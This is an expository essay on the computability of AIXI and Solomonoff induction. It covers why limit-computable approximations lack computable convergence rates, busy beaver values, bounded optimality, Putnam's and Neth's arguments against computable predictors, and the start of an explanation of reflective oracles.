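Hutter's 2005 book defined AIXI with an infinite horizon by the iterative value, which counts only the rewards in futures that go on for ever. On some reference machines, no limit-computable policy is even ε-optimal for that definition, so by this argument it should be useless. Yet a program based on it can still make the same choices as one based on the recursive definition. Suppose two engineers each start from one of the definitions and cut the horizon off at 50 cycles. The iterative program weights each reward by the total probability of all the 50-cycle histories that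 contain it, while the recursive program weights it by the probability of the history up to that reward. If the engineers' model of the world always produces a next percept, as an ordinary simulator does, the two weights are equal and the programs make the same choices. For example, a reward in cycle 3 that arrives with probability 0.2 has weight 0.2 in both programs, because the probabilities of all its continuations add up to 0.2.

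A function can also fail the criterion because of inputs that almost never occur. On Leike and Hutter's special machine, the agent faces a single question in its life, about program n, after an opening run of n 1s. If the observations came from fair coin flips, the chance of a run of 20 or more would be about one in a million. A table of 20 answers, all about programs short enough to settle by inspection, would then be enough in practically every life. Even so, no program's guesses would yield the whole policy.

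The criterion still has some value as a warning sign. The iterative value fails it and also ignores the rewards in any future that ends, which is a defect in a definition of expected reward regardless of computability. A researcher choosing between two definitions has good reason to prefer the limit-computable one. The claim that nothing can be learned from the other is much stronger, and Leike and Hutter state it without arguing for it at length.

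### Whether theorems about AIXI hold for its approximations

Other objections to AIXI do not use the hierarchy. In an online exchange about AIXI, one critic argued that uncomputability introduces a contradiction into any proof that relies on it, much as in Gödel's theorem. Researchers could avoid the contradiction by working with computable approximations, but then each proof would hold for only one approximation, and extending it to another would require further theorems.

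The claim that AIXI is contradictory is wrong. AIXI is a well-defined function, like the function that is 1 for programs that halt and 0 for the rest. A contradiction arises only if we also assume that a program computes AIXI, or that AIXI is part of one of the computable environments it considers.

The part about approximations is a serious problem, but how serious depends on what the theorem is about. "No policy has a higher expected reward under ξ than AIXI" is a statement about all policies, so it covers every program anyone will ever write. So does Leike's result that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Other theorems describe AIXI's own behaviour, for example that its estimate of how well it will do converges to the truth. These imply nothing about a program that merely resembles AIXI.

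Even a very good approximation of AIXI may choose different actions. Suppose AIXI values action α at 0.500 and action β at 0.499. A program whose estimates are off by up to 0.002 may take β, which AIXI would never do. The program loses only 0.001 of value, so a guarantee about value still nearly holds. But if β is irreversible, people may care more about whether the agent ever takes it than about the lost value.

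Researchers who defend AIXI reply that its failures are informative because they are well defined. AIXI has unlimited computation and updates its beliefs perfectly, so if it still has a problem, neither of these is enough to solve it. Leike, for example, describes an agent whose prior keeps it on a poor policy forever. His example shows that nobody can rely on computing power alone to repair a bad prior. A real system with a similar prior wouldn't necessarily get stuck, though, because its errors might happen to make it explore.

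This reply seems right to me, but it lets a defender of AIXI use only some of the theorems in the literature. Results about all policies apply to real programs, and so do demonstrations that something is insufficient. Favorable results about AIXI itself have to be proved again for each approximation.

### The best agent for a limited machine

A different worry is that the best agent for a real computer may look nothing like AIXI. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian gave this idea a formal basis in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They start from a particular machine and ask which program does best on it:

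best program = argmax over l of V(l, M, E), where l ranges over the programs that machine M can run.

Here E is a class of environments and V measures how well the agent does in them. The environment keeps changing while the agent calculates, so slow calculation lowers the score. Russell and Subramanian call the program that scores highest on a given machine bounded optimal. AIXI's definition doesn't include a machine, so the time needed for its calculations doesn't affect its score.

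The best action for an agent with unlimited computation can be the wrong one for an agent with limited computation. Suppose a chess player can choose between a complicated line that wins with perfect play and a quiet one that leads to a certain draw. A win counts 1, a draw 1/2 and a loss 0. An agent with unlimited computation takes the complicated line and scores 1. A player who can examine only a thousand positions per move finds the win one time in five and loses otherwise, so its expected score is 0.2 on the complicated line and 0.5 on the quiet one. The best program with that limit therefore takes the draw. Training it to copy the ideal player's first move would lower its expected score by 0.3.

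This objection applies to any ideal that ignores the time and computation that thinking takes, including perfect chess, which is computable, so it does not depend on AIXI's uncomputability. I think it is the strongest reason to doubt that AIXI is a good template for design.

Bounded optimality has difficulties of its own. For a machine with 1,000 bits of program memory there are at most 2^1000 programs, so a best one exists, but the definition doesn't help anyone find it. A slightly different machine may also have a different best program. Russell and Subramanian therefore proposed a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well as the best program does on the original machine, in all sufficiently complex environments.

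Bounded optimality also requires someone to choose a class of environments and decide how much weight each one gets. This is fairly easy for a mail-sorting robot, but for an agent that should cope with anything, the universal mixture ξ is one of the few worked-out proposals. The two theories therefore fit together better than the objection suggests. The bounded-optimal program is itself a policy, and under ξ it can't score higher than AIXI. Some of AIXI's defenders add that nobody can yet predict in detail how future systems will economise on computation, so it may be wise for a theory not to specify a method. That is a reason to keep AIXI as a reference point, but it doesn't help a designer who has to decide how to economise now.

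### Solomonoff induction as an ideal for machine learning

Sterkenburg doubts that even the predictive half of AIXI is very useful as an ideal. Solomonoff proposed that his predictor could be a "gold standard" for methods that learn from data. Nobody can run it, but one can approach it by limiting the number of computation steps and raising the limit as computers improve. Sterkenburg compares this to ideal epistemology, in which philosophers study norms of rationality that humans are too limited to satisfy but might approximate.

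Sterkenburg first asks whether this is a good description of what the field of machine learning does, and answers that it describes every computable predictor equally well. For any such predictor, one can choose a universal machine and a resource limit such that the predictor is the only program the machine reaches within the limit. A spam filter then counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, and so does a program that always predicts 0. People on both sides of the online debates sometimes agree that every working AI system is in some sense an approximation of AIXI. Sterkenburg's construction shows why this doesn't help AIXI's defenders, since useless programs can be called approximations in the same way.

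Researchers may or may not be approximating Solomonoff's predictor now, but Sterkenburg thinks the advice that they should is almost empty. There are infinitely many such predictors, including one for each choice of reference machine, and all of them are guaranteed to eventually learn every computable source. The theory gives no reason to prefer one, and it doesn't help to rank their approximations in the short term. Every computable approximation also loses the guarantee, which the philosopher Sven Neth has made part of a dilemma for the theory's defenders. That leaves only the advice to include as many hypotheses as possible. Sterkenburg thinks it is more useful to accept that every real learning method is biased towards some patterns, and to think hard about which bias suits the data.

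M learns every computable source because it gives any sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the source gives it. Sterkenburg argues that this property produces the learning guarantee, not the extra weight that advocates of Solomonoff induction would give to simple hypotheses. One can define exactly the same class of predictors without mentioning short programs.

The theory partly answers the charge of emptiness by showing that including more hypotheses adds little to a predictor's loss. A predictor's loss, in bits, is −log2 of the probability it gave to what actually happened. On any sequence of any length, a mixture that gives a predictor weight w loses at most −log2 w bits more than that predictor does. Suppose a company mixes its existing predictor with a new one, half and half. If the new one is worthless, the mixture loses at most one bit more than the old predictor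 over the whole life of the system. If the new one is better by 0.01 bits per symbol, then after a million symbols the mixture is almost 10,000 bits ahead of the old predictor.

That is real guidance, but it doesn't answer the objection to Solomonoff's definition. The bound holds for any mixture, including a mixture of two small computable predictors, so the uncomputable limit adds nothing to it. The bound also ignores the extra computation needed to run two predictors instead of one, which is usually what matters most. I think Sterkenburg is mostly right about how to design a learning method, but his argument has less force against someone who wants to know what no learning method could ever do.

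### AIXI as an upper limit on intelligence

Genewein and colleagues put AIXI to this second use. Their report, written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, is about how AI might develop beyond human level into artificial superintelligence, which they describe as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. They use the Legg–Hutter score as a scale on which such systems might lie. The score is the expected reward an agent earns across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction, so it marks the top of the scale. Hutter and Shane Legg, who devised the score, co-wrote the report, so it isn't an endorsement from outside the field.

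They are fairly modest about what the theory has achieved. They write that neither AIXI nor the score is computable, and that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. They compare it to thermodynamics, which isn't a recipe for building a modern combustion engine.

The comparison between AIXI and a perfect heat engine is helpful partly because of where the two differ. Thermodynamics implies that no engine running between 600 and 300 kelvin can turn more than 1 − 300/600, or half, of its heat into work. An engine that reaches 40% can therefore improve by at most ten percentage points, and a claim of 60% is false. Engineers can calculate this limit without building a perfect engine, and they could use it long before anyone came close to it.

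AIXI sets a similar limit, but its numerical value isn't known. In an environment that never ends, a program can compute ever better lower bounds on the best achievable score, but known methods don't show how far those bounds are from the maximum. So nobody can say that a system has reached 40% of the maximum, or rule out a claimed score unless it exceeds the largest possible reward.

The order of the agents below AIXI isn't fixed either. Suppose agent A earns 1 in the first of two environments and 0 in the second, and agent B does the reverse. A is the more intelligent agent if the reference machine gives the first environment nine times the weight of the second, and B is if the weights are swapped. AIXI ranks first both times, but it is a different AIXI because the prior has changed. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and that an average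 over all computable worlds may not be the right measure for AI systems meant to be useful in this one.

AIXI is also not an upper limit on performance in any particular test. Genewein and colleagues point out that a more specialised algorithm, such as a large neural network, may beat AIXI on a given benchmark. An agent built for a single task can have the answer built in, whereas AIXI has to learn it. AIXI is guaranteed to win only eventually, as the set of tasks becomes broader. Because AIXI is a learning algorithm, the fair comparison is with a network together with its training procedure. To compare AIXI with an already trained network, one would first have to give AIXI the same training data.

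The limit lets us distinguish between what an agent can gain from more computation and what it can learn only from data. If the next ten observations are fair coin flips, AIXI will mispredict five of them on average, and so will any other predictor. An agent in a world with an unmarked trap can't work out by thought alone where the trap is. Claims that a superintelligence would deduce such things are mistaken, and we can show this without knowing how it works. Genewein and colleagues cite the best possible data efficiency as one of the limits the AIXI framework makes precise.

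Real systems also face limits that AIXI doesn't. Genewein and colleagues list the speed of light, the energy that computation requires, and the time it takes to run experiments that nobody can simulate accurately. AIXI computes without using time or energy, so the best physically possible agent may score far below it, and the theory gives no estimate of the gap. Genewein and colleagues also say that some algorithms approach AIXI from below and provably improve with more computation, but that brute-force versions would need very rapidly growing resources for linear gains in intelligence. Knowing that an algorithm will improve is therefore little help in deciding whether ten times as much hardware would be worth the money.

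## Why convergence in the limit comes without a computable rate

When running an approximation, it is useful to know how far the current answer is from the final one. If a function is limit computable but not computable, as Solomonoff's predictions are, no program can calculate that distance for every input.

### The proof

Let φ(x, k) be a program's guess at f(x) at stage k, and suppose that for every input x the guesses converge to f(x). A modulus of convergence is a function m(x, ε) that gives a stage from which the guesses stay within ε of the right value:

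|φ(x, k) − f(x)| ≤ ε for every k ≥ m(x, ε).

Suppose some program computes m. Then we can compute f with a program that takes x and ε, computes the stage K = m(x, ε), runs the approximation up to stage K, prints φ(x, K) and halts. Each step takes finite time, and the printed value is within ε of f(x). This works for every x and ε, so f is computable.

Therefore, if f is not computable, φ has no computable modulus. The argument depends only on φ converging to f, so no other approximation of f has a computable modulus either.

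Conversely, if f is computable, a program can print f(x) to within 2^(−k) at stage k, so an observer knows that the error is below 1/1000 from stage 10 on. A limit-computable function is therefore computable exactly when some approximation to it has a computable modulus.

When f is uncomputable, the theorem also rules out a computable upper bound on the waiting time, because such a bound would itself be a computable modulus. Watching the guesses doesn't help either, as with the common rule of stopping an iterative calculation once the answer has stayed the same for a million stages. If such a rule always stopped, and always on a guess within ε, we could use its stopping stage as K in the proof, and f would be computable. So for an uncomputable f, any rule that always stops will sometimes stop on a guess that isn't within ε.

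A halting oracle could compute the modulus. *The Limit Lemma* (2022), a set of Dartmouth course notes, gives the argument for functions with whole-number values. Whether the guess for x will change after stage s is a halting question, because a program that searches for a later change halts only if there is one. The oracle can answer this question for s = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the answer is no. An ordinary program can only report the last change it has seen so far. Its reports also converge, but again without a computable modulus.

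Placing a function in Δ2 but outside Δ1 establishes only this about rates of convergence: no single program gives a sufficient waiting time for every input. The wait may still be short for any particular input, or for most inputs.

The theorem applies to Solomonoff's predictions on every reference machine, because no choice of machine makes them computable. It applies to ε-optimal AIXI with the recursive value on Leike and Hutter's specially built machine. On other machines, some approximation has a computable modulus if and only if some ε-optimal policy is computable, and whether one is computable is an open question.

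### Fast and slow approximations of one function

For any finite set of inputs, some approximation is right from the first stage, because a program can store the right answers in a table. The program looks up these inputs at stage 1 and makes the ordinary guess for all others, so its guesses still converge to the right answer on every input. For a real-valued function such as Solomonoff's prior M, the table can hold the values for finitely many strings to, say, 50 digits. Such an approximation exists even if we have no way of finding the right table.

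Another approximation of the same function can be as slow as we like. It could answer "halts" for every program until stage 10^100, and only then start to guess in the ordinary way. The delay can also grow with the input, lasting until stage 2^n for program n or following any other computable schedule. All these approximations converge to the same function, so its place in the hierarchy is the same whichever one we pick. How long we wait on the inputs we care about depends on the algorithm.

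The number of stages doesn't measure the amount of work, because the definition of limit computability sets no bound on how long a program may spend on one stage. A program that simulates 2^k steps at stage k reaches a billion steps by stage 30, but it still has to carry them all out.

Two functions with no computable modulus can also differ in how many inputs a program can settle. The Kolmogorov complexity C(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A program can approximate C(x) from above by running all programs up to a length slightly greater than that of x and keeping the shortest one that has printed x so far. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, points out that no program can decide in general whether the current value is final. The halting problem has the same difficulty, but a program can settle it for infinitely many inputs,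 such as all programs without loops. By contrast, a program that never gives a wrong value for C can give values for only finitely many strings.

Vitányi's proof works roughly as follows. Suppose a program correctly computed the Kolmogorov complexity of infinitely many strings. We could then search its outputs for a string whose complexity is at least a million bits and print the first one we find. The search program would need about 20 bits to store the number one million, plus a fixed amount of other code, perhaps a few thousand bits. So a program of a few thousand bits would print a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print, which is a contradiction.

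We may get a rate if we assume something about where the inputs come from. Vitányi cites a result that, for data from a source in a specific class of models, a program can approximate C so that the probability of an error larger than k falls exponentially as k grows.

### How long small machines run

A Turing machine is a formal model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape and switches between a fixed number of states. In 1962 Tibor Radó defined S(n) as the largest number of steps that any n-state, two-symbol machine takes before halting, counting only machines that halt when started on a blank tape. When an observer guesses by simulation, as before, the guess about an n-state machine never changes after step S(n). S is therefore a modulus for the halting guess, so no program can compute S or any function that is always at least as large.

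Mathematicians can still work out individual values of the busy beaver function, and the first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107. There are about seven billion 4-state machines, and any of them that halts on a blank tape does so within 107 steps.

The fifth Busy Beaver value is 47,176,870. An online collaboration proved it in 2024, and *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) gives the details. The proof determines whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts, and these represent all 17 trillion machines with five states. Coq, a program that verifies formal proofs, checked every step. A modern computer can easily simulate 47 million steps, but it is much harder to show that the remaining machines never halt. One of them enters a repeating loop only after more than 5 × 10^51 steps. The guess "does not halt" was right for this machine from the start, but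 no computer could have simulated it long enough to reach the loop.

Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the 5-state machine that runs for 47,176,870 steps in 1989. For the next 35 years, anyone who simulated 5-state machines for that many steps would have been right about which ones halt, but couldn't have known it. In 1990 Allen Brady, who had proved the value for four states, predicted that nobody would ever prove the one for five.

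For six states, only lower bounds are available. The bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)* page lists a machine that a contributor called mxdys discovered in June 2025. It halts after more than

10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.10 steps.

Here 10↑↑n stands for a tower of n tens, so 10↑↑3 is 10^(10^10), a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. We evaluate the bound from the right. The rightmost part, 10↑↑8.10, is slightly more than a tower of eight tens. That number is the height of a second tower, whose value is the height of a third. A computer that had run 10^18 steps per second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10^36 steps. The record from 2022 was a tower of about 15 tens, and Quanta Magazine (2025) noted that nobody could write out even that number with a digit carved into every atom in the cosmos.

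According to the bbchallenge wiki, researchers handle machines like mxdys's with programs that prove general rules about what a machine does to certain patterns on its tape, rather than by simulating every step. The program can then apply a rule once where ordinary simulation would take an astronomical number of steps. Both methods approximate the same function, but an observer who simulates this machine step by step will guess "does not halt" for longer than any computer could run, while a program that finds the right rules can correct the guess quickly.

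The faster method doesn't settle every case. At the end of October 2026, the wiki listed 608 undecided 6-state machines, counting equivalent ones once. Settling one of the harder machines, Antihydra, would require solving a problem similar to the Collatz conjecture, an old unsolved question about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n by 3n + 1. Probabilistic arguments suggest that Antihydra never halts, so the guess "does not halt" is probably right already, but nobody can confirm it.

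For larger machines, even a proof may be impossible. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, and halts if it finds one. If the theory is consistent, the machine never halts, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the theory can't prove this. S(748) is still a definite number, but the theory can't prove its value either, because a proof of that value would let us settle whether the machine halts by simulating it for S(748) steps. The same reasoning applies to every larger number of states, so if set theory is consistent, it can prove the value of S(n) for at most 747 values of n.

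These waiting times carry over to the agent on Leike and Hutter's special machine, where the agent should take β if program n halts and α otherwise. An approximation that relies on simulation outputs α until the simulated program halts. It switches to β almost at once if program n halts after 107 steps, but if program n is mxdys's machine, it keeps outputting α, the wrong action, for as long as anyone could run it.

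### A program that finishes late

Solomonoff's prior has the same difficulty, because short programs have the largest weights and can take a very long time to print their output.

Suppose an observer has seen a string x and wants the probability that the next bit is 1. We measure probability in units of 2^(−12), the weight of a 12-bit program. The programs that have printed x followed by 0 so far contribute 4 units, and those that have printed x followed by 1 contribute 1 unit. With Solomonoff's rescaling, the estimated probability of a 1 is 1/5. Then an 8-bit program that has been running since the beginning finally prints x followed by 1. Its weight is 2^(−8), or 16 units, so the estimate rises to 17/21, or about 0.81.

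Each total is a lower bound that can only rise, but it has no error bar because the observer doesn't know how much weight is still to come. The observer could try to construct one by tracking the programs that are still running. Suppose that before the 8-bit program finished, 4,061 of the 4,096 units belonged to programs whose output had already differed from x. Of the other 35 units, 5 had gone to one continuation or the other and 30 were undecided. If all 30 went to 0, the final probability of a 1 would be 1/35, and if they all went to 1, it would be 31/35. After the 8-bit program finishes, 14 units are undecided, and the range narrows to between 17/35 and 31/35.

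A program can compute these ranges, and they are correct, but they may never shrink to a point. Suppose that 4 of the last 14 units eventually go to 0 and the other 10 belong to programs that loop forever without printing another bit. The true value is then 17/25, or 0.68, but the observer's range never narrows past 17/35 to 27/35, which is roughly 0.49 to 0.77. To narrow it further, the observer would have to know that the looping programs will never print another bit, and no program can establish this in general.

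If M lost no mass, every undecided unit would eventually be decided and the range would close. The observer could then run the computation until the range was as narrow as required, so M would be computable. The same reasoning applies to a lower semicomputable environment that never ends, where the error in each lower bound is at most the amount by which the bounds' total falls short of 1. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) gives a one-line version of the proof for probabilities on a list of separate outcomes. Since M is not computable, it must lose mass on every reference machine.

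Solomonoff's rescaling removes the loss but doesn't restore the error bound. The rescaled estimates for the two continuations add up to 1 at every stage, so their sum doesn't show how much is still missing. In the example, the estimates are 4/5 and 1/5 at first, and 4/21 and 17/21 later.

Approximations without a modulus still have some use. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) explains that a program can use an approximation from above to list all the inputs whose value is at most n. Similarly, once a program approximating M from below has found 17 units for x followed by 1, M must give this string at least 17 units. An approximation that can move in both directions, such as the one for Solomonoff's predictions, doesn't by itself provide such bounds.

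Leike and Hutter describe the convergence of Solomonoff induction as "extremely fast", meaning that an exact predictor makes few errors. The error count doesn't include the computation behind each prediction. On the sequence that the 8-bit program prints, the exact predictor makes at most eight errors, however long the sequence. A predictor that allows each program a million steps per bit would never get the next bit from the 8-bit program if that program needed a billion steps per bit, so the limit of eight errors would no longer apply.

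## The argument that a limit-computable agent can be approximated in practice

In an online debate about AIXI, one commenter granted that Solomonoff's prior is uncomputable but said people can approximate it "to arbitrary precision if you've got the processing power". On this view, hardware is the only obstacle to using AIXI in practice. The research literature can seem to support this view because it describes limit-computable functions in similar terms.

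### The vocabulary of approximation

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, define two kinds of approximation side by side. A function f is estimable if some program φ satisfies

|f(x) − φ(x, k)| < 1/k

for every input x and every stage k. Anyone who needs an error below 1/1000 can stop at stage 1000. Estimable is another name for computable (Δ1). A function is "limit-computable (or approximable)" if φ(x, k) merely converges to f(x) as k grows. Wyeth and colleagues describe the estimable kind as approximation to "arbitrary pre-specified precision" and the limit-computable kind as approximation to "arbitrary but unknown precision". In everyday English "approximable" suggests that one can choose the precision, but here it is the name of the weaker notion. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with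 Reflective Oracles*, makes the difference explicit by defining limit computability "with no computable rate of convergence required".

The term "anytime algorithm" is misleading in a similar way. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) use it in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* with the caveat that the answer will be close to the correct one if the program ran long enough "(which we do not know)". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where two of the three worked, announced the result in *New paper* (2016). The announcement dropped the caveat and said the devices their agents use are limit computable, "and so allow for approximation by anytime algorithms".

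An anytime algorithm usually gives better answers the longer it runs. A route planner, for example, can measure every route it finds and keep the shortest, so its answer never gets worse. A program that approximates Solomonoff's predictions has nothing to measure its estimates against, and a later estimate can be worse than an earlier one.

Four phrases from this literature have a reading that the theorems support and another that they don't:

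| Phrase | Supported reading | Unsupported reading |
|---|---|---|
| f is "approximable" | Some program's guesses converge to f(x) for every input x. | One can choose an error and know when the guess is within it. |
| An "anytime algorithm" computes f | One can stop the program at any stage and read off a guess. | The guess is already useful and improves with every stage. |
| f "cannot be approximated using finite computation" | No ordinary program's guesses converge to f(x) for every x. | If f can be approximated, a budget fixed in advance is enough. |
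| f can be "approximated arbitrarily closely" | For every input and every error, the guesses stay within that error from some stage on. | For every error, one can build a machine that stays within it on all inputs. |

When AIXI is defined with the iterative value, as Hutter first defined it, even the supported readings are false on some reference machines. Leike and Hutter's 2015 results therefore corrected Hutter's earlier description of AIXI as "only limit-computable". That description is correct for ε-optimal policies under the recursive value.

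### From a converging program to a bigger computer

For an agent that really is limit computable, the commenter's reasoning has four steps:

1. Some program's guesses converge to what the ideal agent would do after every history.
2. So for each history, the guess is right from some stage on.
3. A bigger computer reaches later stages in the same time.
4. So a big enough computer will do what the ideal agent would do.

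The move to line 4 is a mistake because the stage in line 2 can be different for each history, but line 4 needs one computer that is fast enough for all of them. The same reasoning would conclude that some whole number is larger than all the others because every whole number has a larger one.

The argument still fails if the agent gets more computing time in later cycles. Suppose it runs the approximation for 2^t stages before it acts in cycle t. A program can follow this schedule, so the agent's policy is computable. On Leike and Hutter's special reference machine, no computable policy is ε-optimal for ε = 1/9, so the agent must fall short of that standard after some history. It must do so after infinitely many histories, because a program could correct any finite number of failures with a stored table of actions. A schedule of 2^(2^t) stages may correct some of these failures, but the same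 argument applies to every computable schedule.

Sterkenburg raises a similar problem for anyone who thinks Solomonoff's predictor is within reach. A forecaster has to issue a prediction before the next observation, so it must decide when to stop improving that prediction. If a program can make these decisions, the resulting predictor is computable and therefore fails to learn some computable sequences. Otherwise, the method isn't within reach.

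The argument would work with the added premise that the guesses settle early on the histories the agent will actually encounter. This may be true of some agents in some environments. But limit computability is no evidence for it, because approximations of a function have the same limit whether they settle quickly or slowly.

### Putnam's construction

Stopping early can also prevent a predictor from learning some computable sequences at all, rather than just making it less accurate on a few inputs. Solomonoff's predictor learns every computable sequence, but Putnam's argument shows that no computable predictor does.

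Putnam's sequence always continues with the bit that the predictor considers less likely, or with a 0 if the two are equally likely. (A program may be unable to tell whether a probability is exactly one half. It can instead compute the probability to within 0.01 and append the bit with the lower estimate, which then has a true probability of at most 0.51.)

Laplace's rule of succession, a sensible predictor, gives a 1 the probability (s + 1)/(n + 2) after n bits, of which s were 1s. Before any data this is 1/2, so the construction appends a 0. The probability of a 1 is then 1/3, so it appends a 1. The next two probabilities are 1/2 and 2/5, so it appends a 0 and then a 1, and the sequence continues as 010101… forever. Laplace's rule ignores the order of the bits, so it cannot learn the alternation. It loses at least one bit per observation, or at least 1,000 bits after 1,000 observations.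 If a 20-bit program prints the sequence, Solomonoff's exact predictor loses at most 20 bits in total.

A predictor that covers more patterns still fails on others. Suppose a cut-down Solomonoff predictor runs a million programs for a billion steps each before every bit. It easily learns 010101…, but it never learns the computable sequence printed by a program that runs a copy of the predictor and always prints the bit the copy considers less likely. To print one bit, this program must repeat the predictor's whole computation, about 10^15 steps, while the predictor runs each program for only 10^9. A predictor that ran each program for 10^16 steps and included this one could learn the sequence, but the same construction would give another computable sequence that it could not learn.

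Each approximation learns more sequences than the last if the designer adds programs and time, but none is even partly universal, so in that sense they never get closer to the ideal.

### Neth's dilemma

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, uses Putnam's result against a common defence of Solomonoff induction. Critics object that the prior depends on an arbitrary choice of reference machine and that it is uncomputable. Defenders reply to the first objection that the choice stops mattering as data accumulate, and to the second that one can approximate the prior. Neth argues that they can't give both replies.

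The reply about reference machines depends on the fact that each exact prior gives every string at least some fixed fraction of the probability that any other gives it. Two such priors give probability zero to the same events. By a theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, their predictions about the whole future then converge, except on a set of sequences to which they give probability zero. The exception matters a little even for the exact priors, since Sterkenburg notes that for any two of Solomonoff's predictors there are sequences on which they never converge.

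Computable approximations need not be related in this way. Each gives probability zero to some computable sequence, but not necessarily to the same one. Suppose predictor P gives half its weight to a fair coin and half to the sequence 010101…, while Q gives half to a fair coin and half to an endless run of 0s. On the data 010101…, P gives the eleventh bit a probability of about 0.9995 and soon becomes practically certain. Q rules out its run of 0s at the second bit and gives every later bit a probability of 1/2. Their predictions therefore move further apart as they see more of the same data. Neth cites a 2018 theorem by Nielsen and Stewart that covers such cases. If one prior gives positive probability to something that another rules out, the first must also give positive probability to the two ending up in maximal disagreement about the future.

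Neth concludes that a defender has to choose between the exact priors, whose disagreements eventually disappear but whose predictions nobody can use, and computable approximations, which people can use but which may disagree forever. One could admit only approximations that agree about which events are impossible, but then all of them would rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance, and Solomonoff's theory was supposed to avoid such assumptions.

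A defender might answer that the exact prior expresses her beliefs and the approximation is just a tool for working them out, like a pocket calculator. Neth grants that this would escape the dilemma, but doubts that a physical agent can have an uncomputable prior. The doubt is reasonable, because if two people make the same computable predictions in every situation they could face, it is hard to say what would give them different uncomputable priors.

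Neth points out that the dilemma poses no new problem for a subjective Bayesian, who expects a prior to contain substantive assumptions.

### Time limits and wrong probabilities

Putnam's sequence depends on the predictor it defeats. A time limit can also make a Solomonoff-style method predict badly on a sequence that doesn't depend on its predictions. A researcher constructed such a case while working on logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning probabilities to mathematical facts that one hasn't had time to work out.

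The method draws programs at random, favouring short ones, and lets them use random bits. It runs each program under a time limit, discards any run that got an already verified bit wrong, and takes its next bit from a surviving run. The probability it assigns to the next bit being 1 is the chance that this procedure outputs a 1.

For the sequence, assume a function f whose value f(n) is a single bit that takes 2^n steps to compute. With less time, the best anyone can do is treat f(n) as a coin that comes up 1 with probability 1/3. At even positions n, the sequence is f(n). At odd positions 2k + 1, it is 1 if exactly one of f(2k + 1) and f(10^k) is 1, and 0 otherwise. The time limit at position n is n² steps.

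If k = 3, bit 7 depends on f(7) and f(1000). At position 7 a program has 49 steps, too few to compute either value, so the best probability for a 1 is 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. At position 1000 it has a million steps, but computing f(1000) would take 2^1000 steps, so the best probability is 1/3.

But a million steps are more than enough to compute f(7), which takes 128. If f(7) is 0, bits 7 and 1000 are equal, so a program that repeats its old guess about bit 7 gets both right or both wrong. A program that flips a new coin has to guess correctly twice. The method can't verify bit 7 until it has computed f(1000), long after it has had to predict bit 1000. By then, a run that got either bit wrong fails. Repeating the old guess therefore multiplies a run's chance of survival by at least 1.5. If f(7) is 1, reversing the old guess has the same advantage.

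Such pairs keep occurring at positions 9 and 10,000, 11 and 100,000, and so on. After 20 of them, the programs that reuse old guesses are ahead by more than 3,000 to one, and eventually they outweigh the rest. From then on, the method's probability at positions 10^k switches between 4/9 and 5/9, so it never converges to 1/3.

In exact Solomonoff induction, favouring programs that have predicted well works because every earlier bit is known. Here verification lags behind, so the same rule favours programs that agree with their own unverified guesses. Adding a time limit to a good method can therefore introduce a new kind of error. A proof of limit-computability does not show whether such errors occur, because it concerns only the limit.

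### Guarantees for restricted classes

The best reply to these difficulties is to give up universality openly. For example, we can restrict the predictor to sequences whose nth bit some program can compute in n² steps. A program can list all of these sequences by running every program under that limit and writing 0 whenever one doesn't finish. A weighted mixture over this list is computable and, like any mixture, has a total log loss of at most −log2 w bits on a sequence with weight w.

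This also removes Neth's problem within the class. Two people who use the same list, and give every sequence on it some weight, agree about what is impossible, so their predictions converge on data from the class. The drawback Neth describes remains, since they have assumed more than that the world is computable. For many purposes this drawback is small. For example, nobody has a reason to think that next month's rainfall depends on a long calculation about a particular forecaster's software.

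But an opponent can produce Putnam's sequence in practice. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. A player who can run the other's predictor will always show the side that the predictor considers less likely. The n²-step predictor can't learn such an opponent, because the opponent needs more time than its hypothesis class allows. An agent that may face others as capable as itself needs a hypothesis class that includes agents like itself.

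### Agents that model one another

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that in an infinitely repeated game, players who respond optimally to their beliefs end up playing approximately a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. This holds if each player's prior gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. They called this condition a grain of truth.

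The condition is hard to meet. MIRI gives the example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which every strategy on the list cooperates until some round, or until the opponent defects, and then always defects. The best response to beliefs about such strategies is also on the list. Now add tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move. A player who expects the opponent to always defect, but thinks tit for tat is possible, may do best to defect until the opponent cooperates and then play tit for tat. This strategy is not on the list, and adding it may create a new best response that is also missing.

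Giving the players a halting oracle doesn't help, because they still can't predict machines that have one too. Kusum describes the same difficulty in prediction. With any ordinary oracle, the best predictor for the class of hypotheses that the oracle makes available can't be computed with that oracle, and a stronger oracle only enlarges the class.

#### How a reflective oracle works

Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano gave a solution in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does machine T, with access to this same oracle, output 1 with probability greater than p?" It answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, and it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

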